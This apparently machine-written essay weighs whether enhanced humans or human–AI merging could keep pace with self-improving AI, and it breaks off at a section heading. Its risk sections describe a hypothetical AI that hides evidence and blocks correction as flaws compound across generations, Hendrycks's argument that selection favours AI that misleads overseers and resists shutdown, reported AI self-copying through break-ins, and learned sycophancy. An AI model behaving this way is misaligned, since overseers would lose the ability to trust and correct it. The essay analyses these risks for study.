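# Enhanced Humans and Self-Improving Machines: Coexistence and the Risks to Human Survival

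## Enhanced people and self-improving machines: what the scenario is

The scenario is a society in which people with enhanced minds live and work beside machines that improve themselves. In a research laboratory, for example, one scientist has an implant that links her brain to a computer, another grew from an embryo his parents chose for its genes, and a third has an ordinary brain but does nearly all her thinking with an AI system. AI systems run most of the laboratory's experiments, including experiments on the next generation of AI systems. Someone has to check how the machines are changing themselves, and the worry about human survival starts with the possibility that no one, enhanced or not, can do this fast enough.

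At the end of 2026, AI systems routinely do much of the work of building AI systems, but scientists enhanced by implants are still mostly hypothetical.

An enhanced human is a person whose mental abilities have been raised above their normal level by drugs, genetic selection, a brain implant or close use of AI. A self-improving machine is an AI system that does part or all of the work of making itself or its successor more capable. Mixed intelligences are the whole population of enhanced humans, self-improving machines and combinations of the two, acting in the same society and on the same problems. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) considers what a society of superintelligent agents would be like if its members were humans, machines or "an amalgam of both".

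### Ways to enhance a person

The most familiar way to enhance people is with drugs, such as stimulants taken to sharpen attention or memory. In genetic selection, parents choose among embryos using genetic markers associated with higher ability. Brain implants pass signals between nerve tissue and a computer. Brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software in fine detail, and engineers could then add neurons to the copy, but nobody has achieved this for a human. People can also work closely with AI, which doesn't require changing the body. They give parts of a problem to an AI system and use the results to do things they couldn't do alone.

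Some people who fear advanced AI see these routes as a defence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an online reading list, collects work on gene editing and repeated rounds of embryo selection. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts emulations and implants in one class because both keep the working layout of the human brain, whatever material it runs on. Emulation still fits awkwardly in the list, because it is far from obvious whether the result is an enhanced human or a machine with a human's memories. If people pushed them far enough, implants and close use of AI would both lead to merging, which means joining a human mind to a machine so closely that the two think as one system.

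### Degrees of machine self-improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the company that makes the Claude models, divides the development of self-improving machines into stages. Until 2023, the company's staff wrote all the code. Chatbots then wrote short pieces of code that people copied into their files. Coding agents, AI programs that take actions instead of only answering, then edited whole files themselves. The agents of 2026 run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, which the essay dates only as "20XX?", agents build and train their own successors. Anthropic wrote of that stage, "We are not there yet", and said it might never come.

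*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers partly by who approves changes to an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a set of software tests judges the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system proposes, approves and applies its own improvements. Nearly all the papers fall into the human-on-the-loop category. That is mildly reassuring, though the survey can cover leading laboratories' work only if they choose to publish it, and the most advanced work is the most likely to be missing.

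The survey's central distinction is between bounded and open-ended improvement. Improvement is bounded when an AI system rewrites a program until it passes a fixed set of tests. It becomes open-ended if the system can also rewrite the tests, because nothing outside the system then determines what counts as "better". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that makes a similar distinction. At the lowest level, a system changes its own code without necessarily getting better. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve, and no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

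In its full form, recursive self-improvement means that each AI system designs and builds a more capable successor without human help. Some writers use the term more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting systems speed it up further, whether through better code and designs, better data or a division of labour among many AI systems. In this usage, "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, not that the AI has a mind.

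*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, which may include human researchers, laboratories and computing equipment. Its threshold is the point at which a small gain in AI research ability yields enough extra progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next step. This point isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence. If this is right, progress could become self-reinforcing well before humans stop taking part in the research.

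### One space of cognitive tasks

People and machines share a space of cognitive tasks when a person, a machine, or the two together could do the same work. Who does a task then depends on speed, cost and quality. Writing software became a shared task within a few years, and choosing which research problem to work on may be becoming one.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, January 2026) treats cognition as a matter of degree, a capacity to sense, process and act on information. This lets it compare slime moulds, insect colonies, robots and human–AI pairs along common dimensions. It draws three maps, one for living things without neurons, one for nervous systems and artificial agents, and one for people paired with AI. Positions on the maps are relative and the distances are not exact, so the maps help with comparison but measure very little.

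The second map has a large gap. Artificial systems sit high on computational complexity and low on agency, which Solé and colleagues define as how much a system's own choices matter to its continued existence. Formally, agency is |∂*J*/∂*π*|, the amount by which *J* shifts when the policy *π* shifts. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the total of *V*, the system's distance from breakdown at a given moment, that it can expect over a period under that policy. An animal dies if it stops looking for food, whereas engineers can pause a program, copy it and restart it with nothing lost.

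The looser human–AI pairs are instrumental or co-operative. A robot vacuum cleaner is an instrument that does one task while the person stays in charge. A person and a language model working as collaborators form a co-operative pair, which lasts only as long as their goals and behaviour overlap. In an integrated hybrid, the two partners are so tightly coupled that they share perception, control and decision-making. Merging people with AI would produce hybrids of this kind.

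An integrated hybrid can work well if the person can still monitor, interpret and restrain the combined system, because tight coupling lets corrections travel quickly. But if the person's control weakens while the coupling stays tight, the feedback loop amplifies errors, dependency or delusions instead of correcting them. Solé and colleagues call the result a "humanbot". They list social isolation, emotional imbalance and over-attachment to a constantly approving AI among its possible causes.

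A humanbot need not have low intelligence. This matters for enhancement because making people more intelligent does not automatically make them steadier. The paper is inconsistent here. Its text gives human feedback control as one axis of the map, while the figure caption gives human cognitive complexity. The two are different, and a humanbot can have high cognitive complexity but still fail at feedback control. The warning is also conceptual. Solé and colleagues cite documented cases of flattery and reinforced delusion with GPT-4o, but they do not estimate how common such failures are.

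### Where the idea comes from

Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, describes machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding. Butler thought people were making their own successors and would end up as the machines' well-kept domestic animals. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they need people to feed, repair and build them. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and Butler saw that people had every interest in giving them that ability. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. The letter's tone is playful, but its argument about dependence is serious and still persuasive.

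A century later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a partnership like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent preparing to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Machines could take over that routine work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results, "at least in the early years". Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking in the end. An Air Force study group's forecast left about 15 years for the partnership, but he said the figure might as well be "10 or 500". In 2026 Anthropic still describes the human advantage in similar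 terms, as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) argued that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He therefore wanted to give them the aim of serving people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) claimed that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was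 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because the machine itself would have to supply the instructions for controlling it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge listed four ways superhuman minds might arise. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, the links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the human side of this intelligence amplification and thought it the easier way, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived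 before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be the safer way, but by the end of the essay he no longer believed it. He worried that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one that inherits this tendency. Doubts about whether enhancement would protect people therefore date back to the original proposal.

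### Three bad outcomes

"The end of humanity" can refer to different events, though writers on the subject often treat it as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses extinction in the strict sense that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. This standard is hard to meet because people live all over the planet, and a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if some survived. Anyone who argues that extinction could happen has to explain how the survivors would die too.

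Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Humans kept as comfortable domestic animals, as Butler imagined, would be disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people can usually take the decision back. The danger is that a long series of reasonable delegations gradually erodes the institutions people would need to reverse them. Governments and boards might keep their formal authority throughout.

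A survival risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki also count an irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but can never rebuild. They caution against calculating the chance of avoiding all three outcomes by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one, because the outcomes overlap and may share causes.

Some descendants might be so altered that people would dispute whether humanity had survived. *Against the Empire* (2008) uses "posthuman" for possible descendants whose basic capacities exceed ours so far that they are no longer unambiguously human. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations of human minds carry on. The answer depends on what has to continue. People who care about the species will say yes, while those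 who care about memories, values or a line of descent may say no, and Vinge thought the best imaginable future was one in which humans became their own successors. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that the end of the species would also end humanity's prospects, and they note that anyone who wants to count successors must first define continuity. No measurement can settle this question, but it matters for enhancement because the more people change to keep up with machines, the weaker the claim that humans are the ones keeping up.

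### Keeping pace and staying safe

Oversight means people checking what machines do and how they are changing, with the power to correct or stop them. The oversight gap is the difference between how fast machines change and how fast people can check the changes. Sienicki and Sienicki write *C*(*t*) for what AI systems can do at time *t* and *K*(*t*) for society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The shortfall in control is *G*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) − *K*(*t*), which grows whenever d*C*/d*t* exceeds d*K*/d*t*. Because the oversight gap compares speeds, it corresponds to the growth of *G*, not its size. Neither *C* nor *K* has an agreed unit. *G* may be dangerous even when it is constant, or still leave a safe margin while it grows.

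Anthropic already faces a small version of the problem, because its machines write code faster than its engineers can comfortably review it. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the company's essay, wants societies to work out how to "validate and verify" what AI systems do, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (Axios, 2026). Better tools would raise *K*, and enhanced people might too.

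If checking falls behind anyway, safety has to rest on something else. Good's hope was alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour serves human interests, but Anthropic warns that rare flaws in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Butler's hope was dependence, the degree to which machines need people to keep running, recover from failures and multiply. That protection shrinks as machines learn to do these things alone. The two questions are therefore whether people, enhanced or not, can keep pace with machines that improve themselves and, if they cannot, what keeps people safe.

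## Could people keep up by enhancing themselves or merging with machines?

People who expect machines to surpass human minds have two main plans for keeping up. Some technologists want people to merge with AI, so that there is no separate machine mind to fall behind. Others want to hold AI back for a few decades, raise a generation of far more intelligent people, and let them work out how to build superhuman AI safely. The two plans rest on different premises, though writers often treat them as one.

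### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, in 2016. The next year he explained his reasons to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and nobody is going to stop it.
2. The more separate AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them.
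3. People stay separate from AI mainly because they communicate so slowly, especially when they are sending (two thumbs on a phone).
4. A good enough implant would remove this bottleneck, and the AI would then feel like part of its user.
5. So people should develop such implants before AI gets too far ahead.

Musk compares the AI to the limbic system, the part of the brain behind hunger and fear. Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and by his analogy nobody with a good implant would say that the AI had solved a problem. He also hopes that billions of people would each control a little of the world's AI, so that no single person or machine could dominate the rest. In April 2026 he still described Neuralink this way, testifying that its goal is "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Fortune, 2026).

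The third premise is the weakest. Urban asked Musk about the obvious worry that a computer would still think vastly faster than the brain it was connected to. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". That is a fair answer to whether implants would help at all, but a poor one to whether they would let people keep up.

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already explained why brain implants might not help much. The eyes deliver data to the brain faster than the brain can make sense of it, so faster input would add little. A healthy person could get most of an implant's benefits from a screen, without surgery. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so an implant could not simply copy knowledge from one head to another. Faster output, which Musk could say is his main concern, would help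 only people who think faster than they type, and few people think thousands of times faster.

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish enhancements from tools. A calculator gives its user the right answer without making the user any better at arithmetic. An implant that passes questions to an AI and returns the answers might likewise be a very convenient tool rather than an enhancement. Erler and Müller also find it unclear how Musk expects to get from today's devices to superhuman minds. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a *LIFE* magazine story, that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought. According to Priyadarshini (2026), in *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis*, the company's two implants were still aimed at paralysis and blindness in October 2026.

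Even if the implants worked, Musk's goal of making the AI's suggestions feel like the user's own thoughts would make oversight harder. People have some chance of catching bad advice if they know it came from somewhere else, but much less if it feels like their own idea. Urban warns that a hacker could use a brain interface to change someone's vote without the victim noticing. A misaligned AI connected to the implant would have the same opportunity all the time.

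Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion from a different worry. The argument of Altman, in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, is about conflict:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build superhuman AI.
2. If two species both want to be the dominant one, they will fight.
3. If people and AI merge, there is only one team.
4. So a merge is probably the best case.

Altman used the word "merge" broadly. People could put electrodes in their brains, or they "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already started, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. This breadth undermines the argument, because a person and their chatbot friend are still separate parties whose aims can conflict.

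A closer merge would not guarantee peace either, since humans are a single species and still fight wars. Altman says that everyone on the team should care about everyone else's well-being, and peace would depend entirely on that condition. If people knew how to make an AI care about everyone's well-being, they would already have solved alignment and would not need to merge for safety. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, noticed a related gap in Altman's argument, which assumes the machines will want to bring people along.

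A newer proposal, from 2025–26, is for humans and AI to become one organism, as cells and mitochondria did. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and now neither they nor the cell can live without the other. The argument is that people can't keep a very capable AI as a tool or lock it away, because rivals who give their AI more freedom will win. An AI that rules over people, on this view, has no lasting reason to keep them, so the only stable arrangement that includes people is one in which each side needs the other. To create that dependence, engineers could, for example, require several separate, human-supervised systems to approve any large payment or weapons launch, and train AI systems to need a constant supply of human feedback.

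This proposal recognises that safety depends on whether the machines need people. But mitochondria can't leave the cell because they have lost most of the genes they would need to live alone, while an AI that needs human approval is constrained only by a rule that engineers can delete. The argument also undermines itself, because if competition defeats anyone who keeps AI as a tool, it should also defeat anyone who builds an AI that has to wait for people. It is also far from obvious that humans would be the cell in this analogy rather than the mitochondria.

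*Humanity's Next Leap*, an early-2024 essay, makes a more modest case for merging through wearable devices, such as earbuds that read brain signals. Its best point is that these devices could pick up some tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't write down, and so make the AI more useful as well as the person. That would be a reason to keep humans involved, which Musk and Altman never quite supply. The essay calls augmentation "likely the only way" to keep up with the changes AI will bring, but concedes that nobody knows whether it will be enough.

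Musk himself now sounds doubtful. In a 2026 interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, he said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years and compared their position to that of chimpanzees.

### The case for enhancing people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want nobody to build superhuman AI with anything like today's understanding. They would like more intelligent humans to take on the alignment problem. The book's website gives the reasons in two places, *Why would making humans smarter help?* and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*:

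1. Aligning superhuman AI is probably possible, but today's researchers are very unlikely to manage it on the first critical try.
2. AI can't do the job for them. An AI able to solve the problem would be able enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't check whether its solution was safe.
3. Humans come "pre-aligned". They share basic motives, and other humans can usually follow their reasoning.
4. So the safer way to get a smarter problem-solver is to make humans smarter.

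*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of producing many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably nobody has ever been that intelligent.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a shorter argument for human intelligence amplification, or HIA. Making people less intelligent would not reduce survival risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest one. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. This is a neat argument, but the first step is less obvious than it looks, because a duller species might never have been able to build dangerous AI at all. Risk also need not fall steadily as intelligence rises. Slightly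 cleverer people might build superhuman AI sooner without learning to align it, while much cleverer people might manage both. If so, the first enhanced generation would be the dangerous one.

The obvious objection to this plan is that enhanced researchers would speed up AI as well as alignment. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) takes this objection seriously. His rough guess was that superhuman AI would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If superhuman AI is 20 years away at the ordinary pace of research, the risk on arrival would be 30% by these estimates.

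Now suppose that enhanced people multiply the speed of alignment research by *a* and the speed of AI research by *c*, starting at once. AI arrives after 20/*c* years, and by then researchers have done 20*a*/*c* ordinary years of alignment work. The risk on arrival, in per cent, is

50 − 20*a*/*c*.

If both kinds of research double in speed, the risk is still 30%, but people reach it in half the time. If alignment research goes twice as fast and AI research one and a half times as fast, the risk falls to about 23%. If AI research is the one that doubles and alignment research goes one and a half times as fast, the risk rises to 35%. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and the exact percentages matter much less than the ratio of *a* to *c*.

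McAleese thinks the ratio would probably favour safety. Engineers can build powerful AI by trial and error, whereas alignment may take foresight, planning and mathematical ability, which enhancement would improve. More intelligent people might also be quicker to see why alignment matters. This is plausible, but it depends on alignment remaining a problem that people have to solve by thinking ahead. McAleese himself wants researchers to turn safety problems into concrete benchmarks so that trial and error works there too. If they succeed, brilliant people would lose some of their advantage. The ratio also depends on who employs these people, and AI companies would surely try to hire them.

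Timing is a bigger problem. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years. McAleese concedes that if AI progress is fast, the first enhanced researchers will probably arrive too late. Musk gave the same reason for choosing implants over genetics. According to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all predict superintelligence within five years. If they are roughly right, genetic enhancement can't help unless governments first halt the AI race for decades. Supporters such as tsvibt do assume some kind of delay, but until the children grow up, most of the protection would come from the delay rather than from enhancement.

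Vinge's old worry that enhancement could create a sinister elite also casts doubt on the claim that humans come pre-aligned, and other people might not easily follow the reasoning of someone seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. Even so, the best thing about the proposal is that a very intelligent human is much less of an unknown than a very intelligent machine.

### Why machines might win anyway

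The physicist Stephen Hsu, in Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, hopes that people and machines will improve each other. Smarter people would invent better machine learning, which would find more of the genes behind intelligence and so help produce still smarter people. He expects enhanced humans to drive change for the next century, though they might be "eventually surpassed". But this cycle would be slow, because each generation of enhanced children would have to grow up before they could improve the machines.

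Machines have no such delay, which is the first argument that they would win. A trained AI can be running on a second computer as soon as someone copies the file. Bostrom notes in a short essay that each copy would start with everything its predecessor had learned. Hardware can also be much faster than nerve tissue. Bostrom puts the advantage of an artificial neuron at a factor of a million, and at that speed a mind would get through a year of thinking in about half a minute. Finally, engineers can edit a program, test the result and undo the change if it goes wrong. The human brain did not evolve to be modified, as Yudkowsky (2008) stressed, and a person might not stay sane through a large enough change. If machines can multiply, speed up and improve in these ways while people can't, machines will pull ahead whatever their starting point.

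How soon this happens is much less clear. Faster thinking would not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments take time to run. Copies also need computers to run on, so they would have to wait for hardware if computers were scarce. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a sudden takeover by machines that depends on a "computing overhang", a large stock of cheap computing power already in place when someone writes the right software. Most of the argument against people keeping up would not apply to brain emulations, since they could be copied and sped up like any other software, but the people keeping up would then be programs themselves.

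Bostrom still thinks human enhancement is worth pursuing vigorously. He just doesn't expect biological brains to stay on top in the long run.

### The human as the slowest part

Even a small human share of the work can limit how much machines speed up a project. Suppose a research project would take a person 100 days. Machines take over 95 days' worth of the work and do it 50 times faster, in 1.9 days. A person does the remaining 5 days' worth at normal speed. The project now takes 6.9 days, more than 70% of which is the person's part, so it runs only about 14.5 times faster than before.

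Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If people do a share *h* of the work at *s* times their normal speed, and machines do the rest *m* times faster than a normal person, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h*/*s* + (1 − *h*)/*m*).

| Who does the human 5% | Days for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One person at normal speed | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| One enhanced person, twice as fast | 4.4 | 22.7 |
| Ten ordinary people, dividing it equally | 2.4 | 41.7 |
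| Nobody (machines do it too) | 2.0 | 50 |

Doubling the person's speed helps a lot, but removing the person helps more than twice as much again. A person who stayed involved would have to work nearly 17 times faster than normal to get the project down to 2.2 days. With a person working at normal speed, the project takes at least 5 days, however fast the machines are.

The third row weakens the case for enhancement. If people can divide the human part of the work, a laboratory can hire nine more of them instead of enhancing anyone. Enhancement matters most for work that can't be split, such as a single judgement that depends on understanding the whole project.

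Competition gives laboratories a reason to remove the human, as in the last row. A laboratory that does so finishes almost three and a half projects in the time its rival takes to finish one. It keeps the benefit of the extra speed, while everyone shares the risk from changes that no person checked. Enhancement weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because a laboratory without a human is still 2.2 times as fast as one whose human works at double speed.

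All this assumes that the human adds nothing except delay. Suppose instead that machines working alone produce a sound result in one project out of four, and that a person's judgement raises this to nine out of ten. In 100 days, the machines alone finish 50 projects, of which 12 or 13 are sound. With the person involved, they finish about 14.5, of which 13 are sound, so the person barely improves the result. An enhanced human who works twice as fast and judges equally well would raise the number of sound projects to about 20. But if the machines improve until half of their unaided projects are sound, they produce 25 sound projects alone, so involving even the enhanced human would lower the total.

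In these figures, a failed project only wastes time. The figures also depend on someone being able to tell the failures from the successes, which may have been the human's job. If one failure could be a badly flawed successor to the AI, completing projects faster would not make up for it. A careful laboratory would then keep the person even if that greatly slowed its work, and so would a careless one if the law required it or if customers refused to buy unchecked work. The human's position is safest where errors do serious damage and the people who make them bear the losses. Only trials of human–AI teams can show how often human judgement improves the result.

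### Would the same person come out?

Even if merging with machines let people keep up, the philosopher Susan Schneider questions in *Artificial You* (2019) whether they would still be the same people afterward. In outline, she argues that keeping pace with superhuman AI would require a person to replace or add to much of what they think with. A person survives a change only if enough of whatever makes them that person survives. Nobody knows what that is, and on several leading theories, so large a change would destroy it. Someone who merges may therefore be ending their own life and creating a different, clever person.

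If a person is a particular living brain, replacing the brain with chips looks fatal. Many enthusiasts for merging say instead that a person is a pattern of information, which could move from a brain to a computer. Schneider objects that patterns can be copied. If a machine scanned a woman's brain and started an exact copy while she was still alive, she would not be in two places, and it would be no comfort to her that the copy would carry on after she died. Enhancement is also a problem for the pattern view, because a big enough upgrade changes the pattern and so might replace the person.

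Urban's attempts to imagine merging with an AI suggest how hard the idea is to grasp. He wrote that one night he suddenly understood how the AI would be him, "Fully", but by the next day he could again only picture a separate system talking to him. His experience doesn't settle anything about identity, but it is a reason not to rely on how obvious the idea feels.

The best reply is that people already survive enormous changes. A 60-year-old has little in common with the 6-year-old she used to be, and nobody thinks the child died. Perhaps gradual merging would be like growing up. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters is the continuity of memory, character and intention, which comes in degrees, rather than strict identity. On this view, a merged person who remembers her old life and still loves her children has kept most of what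 she had reason to want.

This reply works fairly well for slow and partial merging. It works less well for a merger fast enough to keep up with self-improving machines, because growing up takes decades. Parfit's view also wouldn't reassure people who care about the survival of the species, since Torres thinks that uploaded minds would count as a new species.

### Could people back out?

*Genesis* (2024), by the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, raises a more practical objection. If AI supplies people's extra mental capacity, they may come to rely on it biologically and psychologically. People who rely on AI to think will find it very hard to challenge it or separate from it. Oversight requires the power to stop a machine, so people could lose the control that merging was supposed to protect.

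A mild version of this is already visible. Torres asked a university class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands, although the instructors had told students not to use AI. The result reflects only how common the students believe the practice to be. Torres suggests that suddenly losing AI would now feel to some students something like reversible brain damage. Losing an implant would be much less reversible after the brain had spent ten years adapting to it.

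Defenders of merging argue, with good reason, that people have irreversibly adopted technologies before and were right to. Almost nobody could go back to living without farming or writing. Urban similarly points out that few of the people who complain about the inventions of the last 250 years would give them up. On this view, the ability to back out is overrated, and a society that insisted on keeping it would have turned down most of what makes life good.

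But relying on AI is more like relying on a supplier than relying on writing, because an AI may have aims of its own and the company behind it can change how it works overnight. That reliance is tolerable when people can switch to another supplier and stay practiced at working without AI, and when some of those with the authority to shut a system down can think without it. Engineers and governments could arrange all of this, but it would slow people down, and the limit that the slowest part puts on overall speed applies here too. Even *Humanity's Next Leap*, which supports merging, expresses hope that people will be able to opt out and doubt that market forces alone would let them.

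## How people could die out or lose control for good

Writers on survival risk describe at least five ways in which a society that includes enhanced humans and self-improving machines could end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Machines turn against people in some of these scenarios, but in others people lose control even though every machine does roughly what its owner asked.

### A flaw that machines pass on

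Suppose an AI system has learned to prefer answers that look right to a reviewer over answers that are right. Its engineers don't notice, because the two are nearly always the same. They let the system design its successor's training, so the successor learns the same preference a little more strongly and gets better at acting on it. After many rounds, the latest system runs laboratories and power grids, and no person has examined how recent systems were trained. If something then goes badly wrong, the system's easiest way to look right may be to hide the evidence and stop anyone from correcting it. People would have lost control, and they could die out if the system also ran something lethal, such as a laboratory that makes viruses.

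Anthropic worries that rare flaws could compound through this process. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks (2023) likewise expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from the original design.

Whether the risk keeps growing with each generation of machines depends on whether flaws persist. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such flaw is then about 10% after 10 generations and 63% after 100. But if each generation's checks also have a 20% chance of finding and removing an old flaw, the chance that the current system is flawed never reaches 5%, however many generations there are. Better machines should also be better at finding flaws, so it is far from clear that flaws would accumulate.

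Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. For example, a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail about 3 times in 10,000. If it made a million decisions a day, that would be about 300 failures a day. A flawed machine might also carefully give its successor exactly the same goals, which would stop the flaw from growing but also preserve it.

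Enhanced humans would be the natural choice to inspect AI systems for flaws, provided they are independent of the systems they inspect. A person whose extra ability comes from working closely with an AI of the same flawed line will tend to miss the same things that AI misses. Someone whose enhancement was genetic would be a better inspector, if she reached adulthood before the inspection was needed.

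### Machines that outcompete people

Hendrycks's main argument is about competition. Natural selection can work on anything that meets three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

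1. Companies and armies that use the most effective AI beat those that don't.
2. AI with looser constraints is often more effective. A system with orders not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one with orders not to break it.
3. AI that people find hard to switch off lasts longer than AI they can switch off easily.
4. Over many generations, AI that gains resources, misleads its overseers and resists shutdown displaces the rest.
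5. People end up like gorillas, whose survival depends on a more intelligent species with other uses for their land.

Hendrycks calls such machines selfish to describe their behaviour, not their motives. Similarly, a parasitic fluke harms an ant without malice when it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it.

As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares today's AI with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they can't read modern learning systems in the same way. The comparison shows that people will give up understanding to get performance, but not that the systems are becoming selfish.

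The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that natural selection comes in degrees, and that AI development is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, borrow ideas from rival products and sometimes start from scratch. They can also select for docility, and customers may well want docile machines even in a ruthless market. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic, and that nothing in this process would give it a desire to dominate.

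This is a strong objection, but sycophancy is an awkward example for it. Hardly anyone intended to breed AI that flatters people. Users rewarded the answers they liked, and this also selected for flattery. Hendrycks had already pointed out that customers select AI that *appears* useful, which is no longer the same as selecting AI that is useful once the AI has more knowledge than they do. A great deal therefore depends on whether the breeders can tell good behaviour from behaviour that only looks good.

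Enhanced humans would probably do more good by choosing which AI systems to develop further, as breeders choose animals, than by competing with them. Hendrycks grants that varied groups make better decisions, but he compares adding people to a team of superhuman AI systems to adding toddlers to a jury. Enhancement might narrow this gap, but the AI systems would keep improving, and each new generation might take only hours to develop.

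Both sides agree that machines that reproduced without supervision would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues started the exchange with a longer paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. The abstract separates "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry thought the paper exaggerated how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues answered in July 2026 that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do it. Copying isn't yet evolution, and a copy still needs hardware that somebody else pays for, but a program that can break into computers has a way to get that hardware.

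A separate argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on selection. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. He is right that a system could know it has to survive and not care, but the assumptions seem more plausible for agents that companies train to finish long tasks whatever gets in the way.

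### When institutions no longer need people

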